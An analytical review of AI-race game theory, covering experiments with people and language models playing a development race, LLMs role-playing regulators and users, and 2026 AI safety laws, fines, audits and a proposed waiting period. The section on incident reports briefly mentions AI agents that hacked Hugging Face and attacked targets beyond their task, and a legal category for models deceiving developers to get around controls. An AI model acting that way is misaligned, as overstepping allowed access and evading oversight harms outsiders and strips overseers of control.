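Rivals' behavior depends less than one might expect on whether risk is private or shared. Stafford and colleagues repeated their analysis with disasters that hurt only the state responsible, and again found that safety improvements could backfire and that a frustrated laggard could be more dangerous than an evenly matched rival.

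Retaliation protects the treaty but fails in the short race, where an unsafe developer gains a winning lead in the first round. Under the treaty, the laggard starts too far behind to win by cheating for one round, and neither side knows how many rounds remain. Foresight does help here, because the threat to resume racing can deter developers before anyone has carried it out. Imitators would first have to see a cheat do badly, which they could not do in a race that happens only once.

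## Experiments with people and language models in the race

Imitators and far-sighted players are both idealisations, and real people may behave like neither when they race only once and can watch a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore paid people to play the race. Other researchers have had language models play it, or play the related games that include regulators and users.

### One race for a prize of £2

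Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online, tested whether they understood the rules and matched them in pairs. Each participant played one race as a company developing a technology. The speeds and round payoffs came from the original example without detection, so unsafe work moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned 1.4 points more per round, whatever the rival did.

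The race lasted at least five rounds. Each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied for the most split the prize. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

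Of these three levels of risk, 0.1 happens to fall in the innovation zone, 0.6 in the dilemma zone and 0.9 in the compliance zone. Over nine rounds, two safe players earn 59 each, and two unsafe players earn 68 each if they avoid a setback. Two safe players therefore earn more on average when the probability of a setback is above 0.13. Always Safe risk-dominates Always Unsafe when that probability is above about 0.66.

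### Higher risk did not make people safe

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be safer at 0.9 than at 0.6, but they found no difference (p = 1 after correcting for multiple comparisons). They also expected attitudes to risk to affect safety. To measure those attitudes, they had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice did not predict how often people were unsafe.

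The researchers added the 0.1 risk level later, after the first participants had departed from the model's predictions. People acted unsafely more often at 0.1 than at 0.6 (p = 0.03) or 0.9 (p = 0.02). (One caption in the paper reverses this order.) But about 69% of the participants at 0.1 were South African, compared with 23% at 0.6, and the effect of risk is not significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

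The next table compares people with imitators under strong selection, using the predictions that Pham and colleagues reconstructed from the same evolutionary model. The average earnings are rough estimates, not results from either paper. They are based on a nine-round race without ties in which the winner is unsafe 16 percentage points more often than the loser, as Pham and colleagues found in the human data.

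| Setback probability if always unsafe | Imitators unsafe | People unsafe | People's average earnings | Earnings if all were safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 64% | about 61 | 59 |
| 0.6 | 98% | 56% | about 42 | 59 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 56% | about 31 | 59 |

On these estimates, a rule that enforced safety at no cost would lower average earnings by about 2 at the lowest risk and raise them by about 17 and 28 at the two higher ones. In theory, imitators choose safety without a rule when the risk is 0.9. The people in this experiment did not, so a rule would have helped them most in the zone where it is unnecessary in theory.

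That does not refute the theory, because the theory describes how a population behaves after many races, whereas these participants had only one race and no chance to copy more successful players. But if the real race also happens only once, the behaviour of inexperienced players could be a better guide than the theory.

The small stakes are a more serious obstacle to applying the result to companies. A firm with lawyers, insurers and a board might respond more strongly to a 90% chance of ruin than a participant in a 20-minute online study who stood to lose £2.

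### Do people cut corners because they are behind?

Since neither prediction held up, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an unsafe choice. These are the main results from their fullest version:

| Factor | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rival was unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 0.002 |
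| Each step ahead, if both were safe in the previous round | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead, if the player was unsafe in the previous round | +0.466 | 0.011 |
| Player was unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | below 0.1 |

For a player who was safe in the previous round and has a typical position in the race, the first coefficient would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 65%. The effect is even larger in a simpler version of the regression, so the tendency to follow a rival into unsafe work is the best-supported finding.

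The claim in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* depends on the second coefficient. After a round in which both players were safe, being one step ahead would lower a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 43%. But if the player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the second and third coefficients add up to +0.17, so a player who was further ahead was slightly more likely to be unsafe again. In the simpler version of the regression, which averages over these situations, being ahead is also associated with slightly more unsafe choices, though not significantly. The effect after both players were safe is not significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the first-round choice.

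In the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, the p-value is 0.057 for the rival's behaviour and 0.064 for the player's position. Fernández Domingos and Han present these patterns as exploratory and warn that they are only associations, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

The rules also gave trailing players a reason other than fear to be unsafe. A player who was sure to lose earned 1.4 more points per round by cutting corners and ran no risk, because only winners could suffer setbacks. Real developers that are losing a race can still cause accidents. An experiment that exposed losers to the same risk as winners would show how much of the effect remains.

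### An evolutionary model with a lot of noise

Fernández Domingos and Han then fitted their four-strategy model to the results. Under strong selection, Always Unsafe dominates when the setback probability is 0.1, the fourth strategy (unsafe first, then copying the rival) dominates at 0.6, and Conditionally Safe dominates at 0.9.

The model fits the human data best with weak selection (β = 0.01) and a 5% chance of a random change of strategy. With selection this weak, a player who sees another earn 40 points more has a 60% chance of copying that player, compared with 50% if earnings had no effect. If players picked among the four strategies at random, half of all choices would be unsafe, close to the 56% seen at the two higher risk levels. The model reproduces the direction of the differences between the three risk levels, but a good fit with this much noise is little evidence that people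 copy whoever earns more.

The fourth strategy exposes a weakness of unconditional safety. Against an Always Safe rival, it makes one unsafe choice, gains half a step and stays ahead for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race at the highest risk level, that single unsafe round carries a 10% chance of a setback and wins the whole prize. An inspector who looked only for repeated unsafe choices would miss it.

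### What the human experiment implies for rules

Fernández Domingos and Han recommend that policy focus on reducing competitive pressure and promoting cooperation. Their experiment could not test this recommendation, because every race had one rival and the same prize. They suggest transparency, commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns as measures for later experiments.

The results bear more directly on penalties. The setback affects payoffs like an inspector who checks the winner at the end of the race and confiscates everything with a probability that rises with each unsafe round. Increasing the maximum probability from 0.6 to 0.9 did not visibly change people's behavior, which is a reason to doubt that developers would respond to a higher expected penalty as smoothly as the formulas assume. However, participants read about a personal setback, not a punishment for breaking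 a rule, and people may respond differently to the two. Both levels of risk were also very high, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of introducing a penalty where none existed.

### Seven language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues gave the same two-player game to seven language models. Two came from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5), two from OpenAI (GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano) and three from Google (Gemini 3 Flash and the Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1 and 3.5). Each model played against a copy of itself in 30 races. The next table shows how often five of the models were unsafe, alongside the human results.

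| Player | Unsafe at 0.1 | Unsafe at 0.6 | Unsafe at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

None of the five language models makes the sharp switch to safety that the evolutionary model predicts between risk levels of 0.6 and 0.9. The Gemini models respond to risk gradually, and the two GPT models hardly respond at all. GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human averages, but it doesn't share people's strong tendency to follow a rival into unsafe work.

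Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Opus 5 cut corners in almost every decision at a setback probability of 0.1 and in almost none at 0.9. Its overall rate implies that it was nearly always safe at 0.6 too. At each level, this choice gives a pair the higher payoff (61 instead of 59 at 0.1, and 59 instead of 27 at 0.6). A rule would therefore correct almost nothing in races between copies of Opus 5. The experiment never paired different models, so it is unknown whether Opus 5 would stay safe against a rival that cut corners.

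Instructions in the prompt had much larger effects than the risk itself. Pham and colleagues told some models how cautious or risk-seeking their company's executive was, on a six-step scale. Going from the most cautious step to the most risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had almost no correlation with how they played (r = −0.015). If a company let an AI agent make such decisions, the company's instructions could matter more than which model it used.

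The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two GPT models. The evolutionary theory predicts that safety is harder to sustain with more players. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily, but there were only ten races for each model, group size and level of risk. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano was unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). With risk-seeking instructions, it was unsafe more often when leading, perhaps because the companies in the lead were those that had already acted unsafely.

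None of these races included a regulator. The seven models are no longer among the strongest available, and there seems to be no published race experiment with newer flagship models. Pham and colleagues report side results for two slightly later models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, which mostly played like the Gemini models.

### Does a model that knows the rules understand the race?

A language model can return a valid move without having followed the game. Pham and colleagues therefore put 685 questions about the race to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and scored its answers:

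| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff from one round | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | 97% |
| Scoring the end of a race | 53% |
| Working out the current state of the race from its history | 37% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

Qwen could repeat the rules but could not use them to follow a race. Its accuracy was 76% when the prompt supplied the result of the relevant calculation and 52% when it didn't. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test. They might well have done far better than Qwen, since most are much more capable, but the experiment doesn't show whether their choices reflect the payoffs or the story around them. The human participants had to pass a test on the rules before starting the race.

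Changing the wording but not the game itself also changed the choices. In one test, Pham and colleagues added a card showing what each move would earn and how much risk it would add. The share of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, although the margins of error overlap. Only 3% of first-round choices changed, so most of the difference built up in later rounds, as each changed move altered the situation for the next.

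In another test, Qwen played the race under eight cover stories. It never chose the unsafe option in a story about technology companies, whatever the level of risk, but in other stories it did so up to about a third of the time. The prompts replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story moved the share of unsafe choices by as much as 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but made no difference when Q meant safe. Qwen also failed the comprehension questions in this test, so its moves are not evidence of how an informed player would weigh speed against safety.

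### Language models as users, developers and regulators

Researchers have also tested language models in games with regulation. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* used the payoffs from *Trust AI Regulation?* and had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play users, developers and regulators. Each game lasted one round or ten, with the same model in all three roles. The enforcement cost was 0.5 or 5, and an unsafe product was either slightly harmful to its user (ε = −0.1) or slightly useful (ε = 0.2).

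When users know nothing about the regulator's record, theory usually predicts that they adopt the product, developers are unsafe and regulators don't enforce the rules. In one-round games, GPT-4o tended to refuse the product as a user and to enforce the rules as a regulator, especially when the bounty for catching unsafe developers was high. When users could adopt only if the regulator enforced, GPT-4o became more trusting and more compliant, even at the high enforcement cost. This option had the opposite effect on Mistral Large. Its users refused the product, its developers were unsafe and its regulators didn't enforce the rules, at either enforcement cost. Theory predicts this outcome only when the cost is high.

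Over ten rounds, the two models' results became more alike. Users played by either model showed mixed or fairly high trust when they knew nothing about the regulator's record, but tended to refuse the product when they could adopt it only if the regulator enforced the rules. But GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation dipped early and then recovered.

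The paper suggests that the models may have absorbed public distrust of AI companies and regulators from their training data. In at least one case, the refusals also went against the user's own interest. If an unsafe product is still slightly useful, a user earns at least 0.8 by adopting it and nothing by refusing, whatever the others do, but GPT-4o still tended to refuse when the enforcement cost was 5. A player pursuing its own payoff would never refuse here, so the refusals cannot be used to predict how self-interested users would respond to a regulator.

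Balabanova and colleagues added commentators as a fourth role and again used GPT-4o and Mistral Large, this time for a single round. As commentators, both models investigated when a correct recommendation brought a large enough gain in reputation. When being correct brought no gain, a larger penalty for being wrong made them investigate more. When commentators investigated developers, the developers were mostly safe and the regulators never enforced, as theory predicts.

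When commentators investigated regulators instead, the regulators still mostly failed to enforce, and developers were unsafe more often than theory predicts. Under the theory's payoffs, a regulator facing a safe developer and a user who follows recommendations should enforce if it expects more than about one in eight commentators to investigate. But the paper's example prompt sets the enforcement cost at 5 instead of 0.5. At that cost, the same regulator would lose 1 by enforcing even if the user adopted the product, so it should do nothing. If the experiments used the printed value, the payoffs rather than the models may explain this departure from theory.

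Another weakness of the prompt is that it describes each role's two actions in words, then lists payoffs for "Option A" and "Option B" without stating which option is which action. For regulators, developers and users, the actions are described in the opposite order from the options. For example, the regulator's description begins with trusting developers to regulate themselves, but the payoffs for Option A are those for enforcing. This would not affect a model that used only the payoffs, but one that relied on the descriptions could easily pick the option for the wrong action. The prompt also tells models to output only their choice, so they cannot first work through the 16 possible outcomes in writing.

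These experiments can show how particular models respond to a particular prompt, which is useful to anyone considering AI agents to draft or enforce rules. They are poor evidence of how companies and agencies run by people behave. In one-round games, the two models produced opposite results on whether conditional trust helps, so a policymaker could support either conclusion by choosing the model.

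### Role-played races between states and companies

The players in all these experiments choose between two predefined moves. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which players can invent their own policies. In its original version, two teams represent states and two represent technology companies. Each turn, the teams decide how to spend their research budgets and choose up to two policy actions without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator then works out the consequences.

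The paper draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Its findings come from structured interviews with the three senior facilitators, who describe races as destabilising and international cooperation as crucial to avoiding catastrophe. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did challenges to their robustness. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

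This fits the models of treaties without an enforcer, in which agreements are possible but fragile. It also shows that players propose agreements even when no researcher has given them that option, which the two-move games cannot show. But the evidence on whether agreements work is weak. Facilitators decide what happens when a team breaks an agreement, so the outcome partly reflects their own views. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so it is unsurprising that its races often turn dangerous. A better test would assign some groups a treaty with inspections and others a treaty without them, and have the results judged by referees who did not know the purpose of the comparison.

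## What the models can and cannot say about AI rules in 2026

The experiments placed people and language models in races with no regulator, or in games with an invented one. There are now real rules to compare with the race models. Most of these rules make unsafe work easier to detect, and few change a developer's speed or its chance of winning the prize.

| Instrument | What it changes in the race model | Status in December 2026 |
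|---|---|---|
| California's incident reports and fines | detection, earnings | in force |
| New York's incident reports and fines | detection, earnings | start in January 2027 |
| Illinois's annual audits | detection | start in 2028 |
| Outside evaluators working inside companies | detection | voluntary |
| A 60 to 90 day wait before a new model helps build the next | speed | proposed |
| Government power to block training or release | speed, prize | proposed |
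| Companies' safety pledges | agreements | voluntary, with some legal backing |

The main duties in all three state laws apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes this as turning self-regulation into legal duties.

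### Fines and the size of the prize

New York's RAISE Act lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same limits. California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's limits were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and California's was reduced from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

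In the usual short race, with a prize of 10,000 and a setback probability of 0.6, an unsafe developer would have to pay about 1,340 in fines over the race, or 13% of the prize, before safety could spread on its own. This assumes that the state collects every time. If ruined developers can't pay, the survivors would have to pay about a third of the prize. The papers don't include these figures, but they follow from the model's payoffs.

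Suppose a company with revenue of $500 million is racing for a prize worth one year's revenue. At 13%, the fines would have to total about $67 million, and more if the prize were larger. The company would reach $67 million after 23 violations under New York's current limits, or three under the original ones.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a higher maximum fine. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For the company in the example, the maximum is still about a quarter of the $67 million.

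Companies also pay these state fines for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or breaking their own frameworks, not for unsafe work as such, so a company that promises little and keeps its word avoids them. New York forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence requirement, but the specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

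The comparison leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which could cost a company much more than the fine. Liability rises with the harm caused, so it is more likely than the fine to matter when the prize is large.

### What reports, audits and resident evaluators would find

Detection in the race model doesn't require anything to have gone wrong, whereas incident reports are mostly made after something has gone wrong. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three states define the term the same way, covering four kinds of incident. Three involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such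 deception.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, and attacked targets unrelated to their task. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls the economic damage minimal and says nobody was hurt, but treats the incident as a warning of catastrophic damage from more capable agents. The state definitions could miss an event of this kind, because it is reportable only if it fits the narrow fourth category.

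Auditors examine a company's practices directly. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires audits, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a wider shift from disclosure to verification. In Illinois, the auditor must have access to unredacted versions of published documents. The company chooses and pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

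Annual audits are also slow. If lapses begin at random times during the year, the next audit is six months away on average. The company then has 30 days after receiving the report to publish it, with redactions. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei's November essay as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company could therefore gain and use a lead before an auditor learned how it got ahead.

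Evaluators working inside the company could find a lapse much sooner. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outsiders such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the kind of access employees have. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, evaluators would see offices, systems and internal risk assessments and could publish their findings, with limited confidentiality and security restrictions. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic for letting evaluators in but argues that the access falls short of what the company promised, partly because it has intellectual property to protect.

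Such evaluators can report what they see, but they cannot fine a company, slow it down or take away its prize. In a short race, detection without one of these penalties changes little. The evaluators would matter far more under an enforceable agreement, because someone has to notice a breach before the company responsible has built a winning lead.

### What a waiting period would do to speed

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes the proposal that corresponds most closely to the speed advantage in the race model. A company that finishes training a significantly more capable AI model would have to wait before using it to improve the next generation. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the suggested wait as perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. Safety work would be exempt, according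 to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

A rough calculation shows what such a wait costs a company that adopts it alone. Suppose each generation takes 180 days, the wait is the only precaution, and the company makes no other progress while it waits. A rival that skips the wait then has the following advantage:

| Length of wait | Rival's speed advantage s | Dilemma zone for two developers |
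|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.08 | 0.07 to 0.69 |
| 60 days | 1.33 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 90 days | 1.50 | 0.33 to 0.78 |

The true advantage would be smaller, because the company could keep using older models and human researchers to improve its next model. But in the dilemma zone, a company that waits alone loses the prize to one that doesn't, no matter how short the wait is.

If both companies must wait 90 days, the careful company loses no time to tests that fit within the wait. A careless company can spend those 90 days doing nothing, but it gains no lead by skipping the tests. Precautions that take 100 days would still put the careful company behind. The effect of the wait therefore depends mainly on how its length compares with the time useful safety work takes.

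Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. Häggström calls this hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that the waits would add only 84 days even if it took six more generations of Claude models to reach the point of no return. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that its competitors will do the same. A developer in the model's dilemma zone would also refuse if it cared only about its own payoff. This can explain Anthropic's refusal, but it doesn't answer Häggström's moral objection, which concerns the people who would die in a catastrophe.

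Rivals abroad are another case of partial coverage. According to Freedom Bunker's account of his essay, Amodei considers American labs rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies stopped all work for 60 to 90 days in every generation and Chinese companies never did, a lead of that size would disappear after two to six generations. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls, and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he asked Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

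Blocking a model's training or release would have a stronger effect, because the developer could lose the prize. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That condition is demanding, and a regulator might not be able to meet it before the race was over. The bill also may not pass. WLRN reports that President Trump dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed.

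### Have companies kept their pledges?

Developers have a mixed record on voluntary safety commitments. The California and New York legislatures found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, but that not all developers provided consistent and sufficient information. Both gave this as a reason to make disclosure mandatory. Anthropic brought in outside evaluators soon after promising to, though with the narrower access that thezvi describes. OpenAI dropped its charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to success.

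In the commitment model, a developer signs and complies, signs and cheats, or openly refuses. Real companies can also rewrite the promise. The state laws allow a large developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could weaken its precautions in the middle of a race and tell its rivals up to a month later. In the model, an agreement relies on signers spotting a refuser before the race begins, so this delay would make it less effective.

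A company can also make one promise to the public and another to the state. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its voluntary safety policy. If the framework is weaker than the policy, the fines apply only to breaches of the framework.

Other steps are too tentative to count as commitments. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments. They slow Anthropic down, so they are more than statements of intent, but the company could end them without breaking a promise.

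An agreement among competitors would also need legal protection. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei wants governments to facilitate safety talks between companies and grant limited exemptions from antitrust law.

### Which zone is the real race in?

Nobody has measured the setback probability, the speed advantage or the length of the race for frontier AI, so the values of 0.6, 1.5 and 100 rounds are examples. Han and colleagues write in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that few researchers have tried to quantify what proposed AI regulation would achieve.

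The setback probability is especially hard to estimate because it concerns losses to the developer. The attack on Hugging Face harmed another company, while OpenAI kept its products and its place in the race. Such an event counts as harm to outsiders in the extended model but is barely a setback in the original one. Frontier AI could therefore have a low setback probability and still be very dangerous to the public. In the original model, it would then fall in the innovation zone, where a safety rule counts as over-regulation.

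The finish line is also unclear. The modellers wrote in The Conversation that there are hundreds of AI races with different goals, and that regulators should find out how long each is likely to last. The state laws sort companies by computing power and revenue, which are poor guides to how long a race will last. One company could use the same model in a short race to automate AI research and a long one to sell office software.

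### Five companies are not 100 imitators

Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers, while the blog post by thezvi discusses five American companies at or near the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. Population size affects the results even if every race has only two developers. In a large population, safety spreads unaided when the probability of a setback is above 0.78. In a population of five, the threshold rises to about 0.85, because a lone safe developer in the smaller population has fewer chances to benefit from others becoming safe.

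The result changes more if all five companies are in the same race and copy only each other. As soon as one company is unsafe, the four safe ones lose the prize to it. The unsafe company then has the highest average payoff at any setback probability below 1, so the others copy it and the compliance zone disappears. In the original model, developers can copy safe ones that win prizes in races where everyone is safe, but a single race among five companies has no such winners once one is unsafe.

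Companies that think ahead might still choose safety. If all five are safe, each expects a fifth of the prize. If only one cut corners, it would win the whole prize sooner, but the risk outweighs this gain when the probability of a setback is above about 0.87. So two reasonable descriptions of the same five companies lead to opposite predictions when the risk is very high.

There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that when job candidates tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies nearly always become more interested in it. The only source for this is his own account. OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators after Anthropic did. But in these cases companies copied a practice that attracted staff or approval, whereas under the Fermi rule developers copy whoever earned the most.

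### Must careful work be slower, and does it always succeed?

If a reputation for safety attracts better researchers, a careful company may be just as fast as a careless one. Safety work can also make a product more useful. The model rules this out by setting s above 1.

The exact value of s, the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work, matters most when it is close to 1. If unsafe work is even slightly faster, the unsafe developer takes the whole prize, and the dilemma zone runs from a risk near zero to about two thirds. If the speeds are equal, two developers tie whatever they do, and safety is the better choice at almost any risk in a short race. This sudden change comes from the assumption that the faster developer always wins. If luck also played a part, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a tiny speed advantage would only slightly raise the chance of winning.

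The other doubtful assumption is that safe developers never suffer a setback. Amodei, who argues that careful companies can make the risks very small, says they can't reduce them to zero, and he reports less serious incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Let q be the setback probability for a developer that is always safe. The two thresholds for p_r become

1 − (1 − q)/s and 1 − (1 − q)/(3s).

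With s at 1.5 and no risk in safe work, the dilemma zone runs from 0.33 to 0.78. If safe developers fail 20% of the time, it runs from 0.47 to 0.82. If precautions always halve the risk, it runs from 0.50 to 0.88. Less effective precautions therefore widen the range in which developers gain more on average by skipping them. Even perfect compliance with a rule would then not prevent every disaster, so the rule's value depends on how well the required precautions work. The original model cannot represent a rule that makes companies spend time on useless tests.

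### Does the winner take everything?

Recent competition doesn't look like a contest that one company wins for good. Amodei thinks the leading American labs are only a few months apart, and new models arrive quickly. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents.

Han and colleagues recognize this possibility in their 2026 review. They note that open and proprietary models can coexist, with different specialities and prices, and that companies may cooperate on safety tests. Yet the same review says AI development often has "winner-takes-most dynamics". The difference between taking most and taking everything is easy to add to the short race. Suppose the first to finish gets a share of the prize and the second gets the rest. With s at 1.5, the payoffs give these results:

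| Share of the prize for finishing first | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.33 to 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.33 to 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| 50% | none |

The case for a rule weakens as the runner-up's share of the prize grows, but the dilemma zone is still wide when the winner takes three quarters. Below 0.33, unsafe work gives developers the higher average payoff, because they still benefit from finishing early in the model.

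Benchmark scores can't settle what the shares are, because two models with equal scores may earn very different amounts, and a week at the top of an index may be worth almost nothing. The largest prize may also lie ahead. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help. If the first company to reach that point could pull away from the rest, today's close contest would be the early part of a winner-takes-all race. If its rivals caught up within a few months, as they do now, the short-race model would greatly overstate the temptation to cut corners. Which of these happens matters more to the case for a rule than any recent ranking does.

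### What survives if the numbers are only illustrations

Han and colleagues write in the review that highly simplified models of populations containing AI agents provide an intuition for large-scale effects. In a passage on people delegating tasks to AI, they add that such models let researchers ask what-if questions, and that experiments must then test the predictions and the assumptions behind them. The modellers don't offer the race as a forecast, but researchers can use it to ask which features of a rule make a difference and why.

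Some conclusions still hold under this reading because they depend on comparisons instead of exact values. If finishing first is worth far more than a fine, the fine won't deter a developer that expects to win by cutting corners. An inspection has to come early enough to change who wins. A promise does little if breaking it has no consequences. These conclusions hold whether s is 1.2 or 2, and whether companies imitate others or plan ahead. They require a large prize for the leader, so they weaken if rivals share the market fairly evenly.

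The advice to leave low-risk races unregulated and to monitor long ones less is less reliable, because it depends on where the thresholds lie, how much an early finish is worth, and leaving out harm to the public. It still carries a useful warning that the losses from precautions can exceed the benefits, and that a regulator that never measures those losses won't notice.

### Measurements that would locate a real race

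Much of the missing information already exists inside companies. Embedded evaluators could collect it without publishing trade secrets, for instance by reporting only averages.

| Quantity | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Speed advantage s | Days that each precaution adds to a model's development, excluding work that would have happened anyway |
| Setback probability p_r | How often serious failures occur after skipped precautions, and how much revenue and market position the developer then loses |
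| Risk of safe work q | The same failures and losses at developers that took the precautions |
| Race length W and prize B | How long a lead lasts, and how much more the leader earns than the runner-up |
| Detection probability p_fo | The share of known lapses, including ones planted as a test, that auditors find, and how soon |
| Harm to outsiders D | Losses to users and third parties that the developer doesn't pay for |

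Anthropic's six-week delay offers a first chance to measure speed. Its researchers presumably kept working on other things, so the company may have lost less than the full six weeks, and it could record how much. One delay at one company wouldn't be enough, but several would give a range.

State reports will be less useful for estimating the setback probability. New York's first summary of incidents is due in January 2028 and Illinois's a year later, and both will combine and anonymize the cases. Catastrophes are also too rare for a count of them to give a reliable estimate. Near misses would provide more data, especially if companies recorded which precautions they had skipped, but a company that reports many near misses may be better at noticing them.

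Estimates of the setback probability and the speed advantage wouldn't have to be very precise. In the original two-developer race, any setback probability between 0.33 and 0.70 falls in the dilemma zone for every speed advantage from 1.1 to 1.5. It may be more urgent to measure how much of the prize goes to the leader, because an even split would eliminate that zone.
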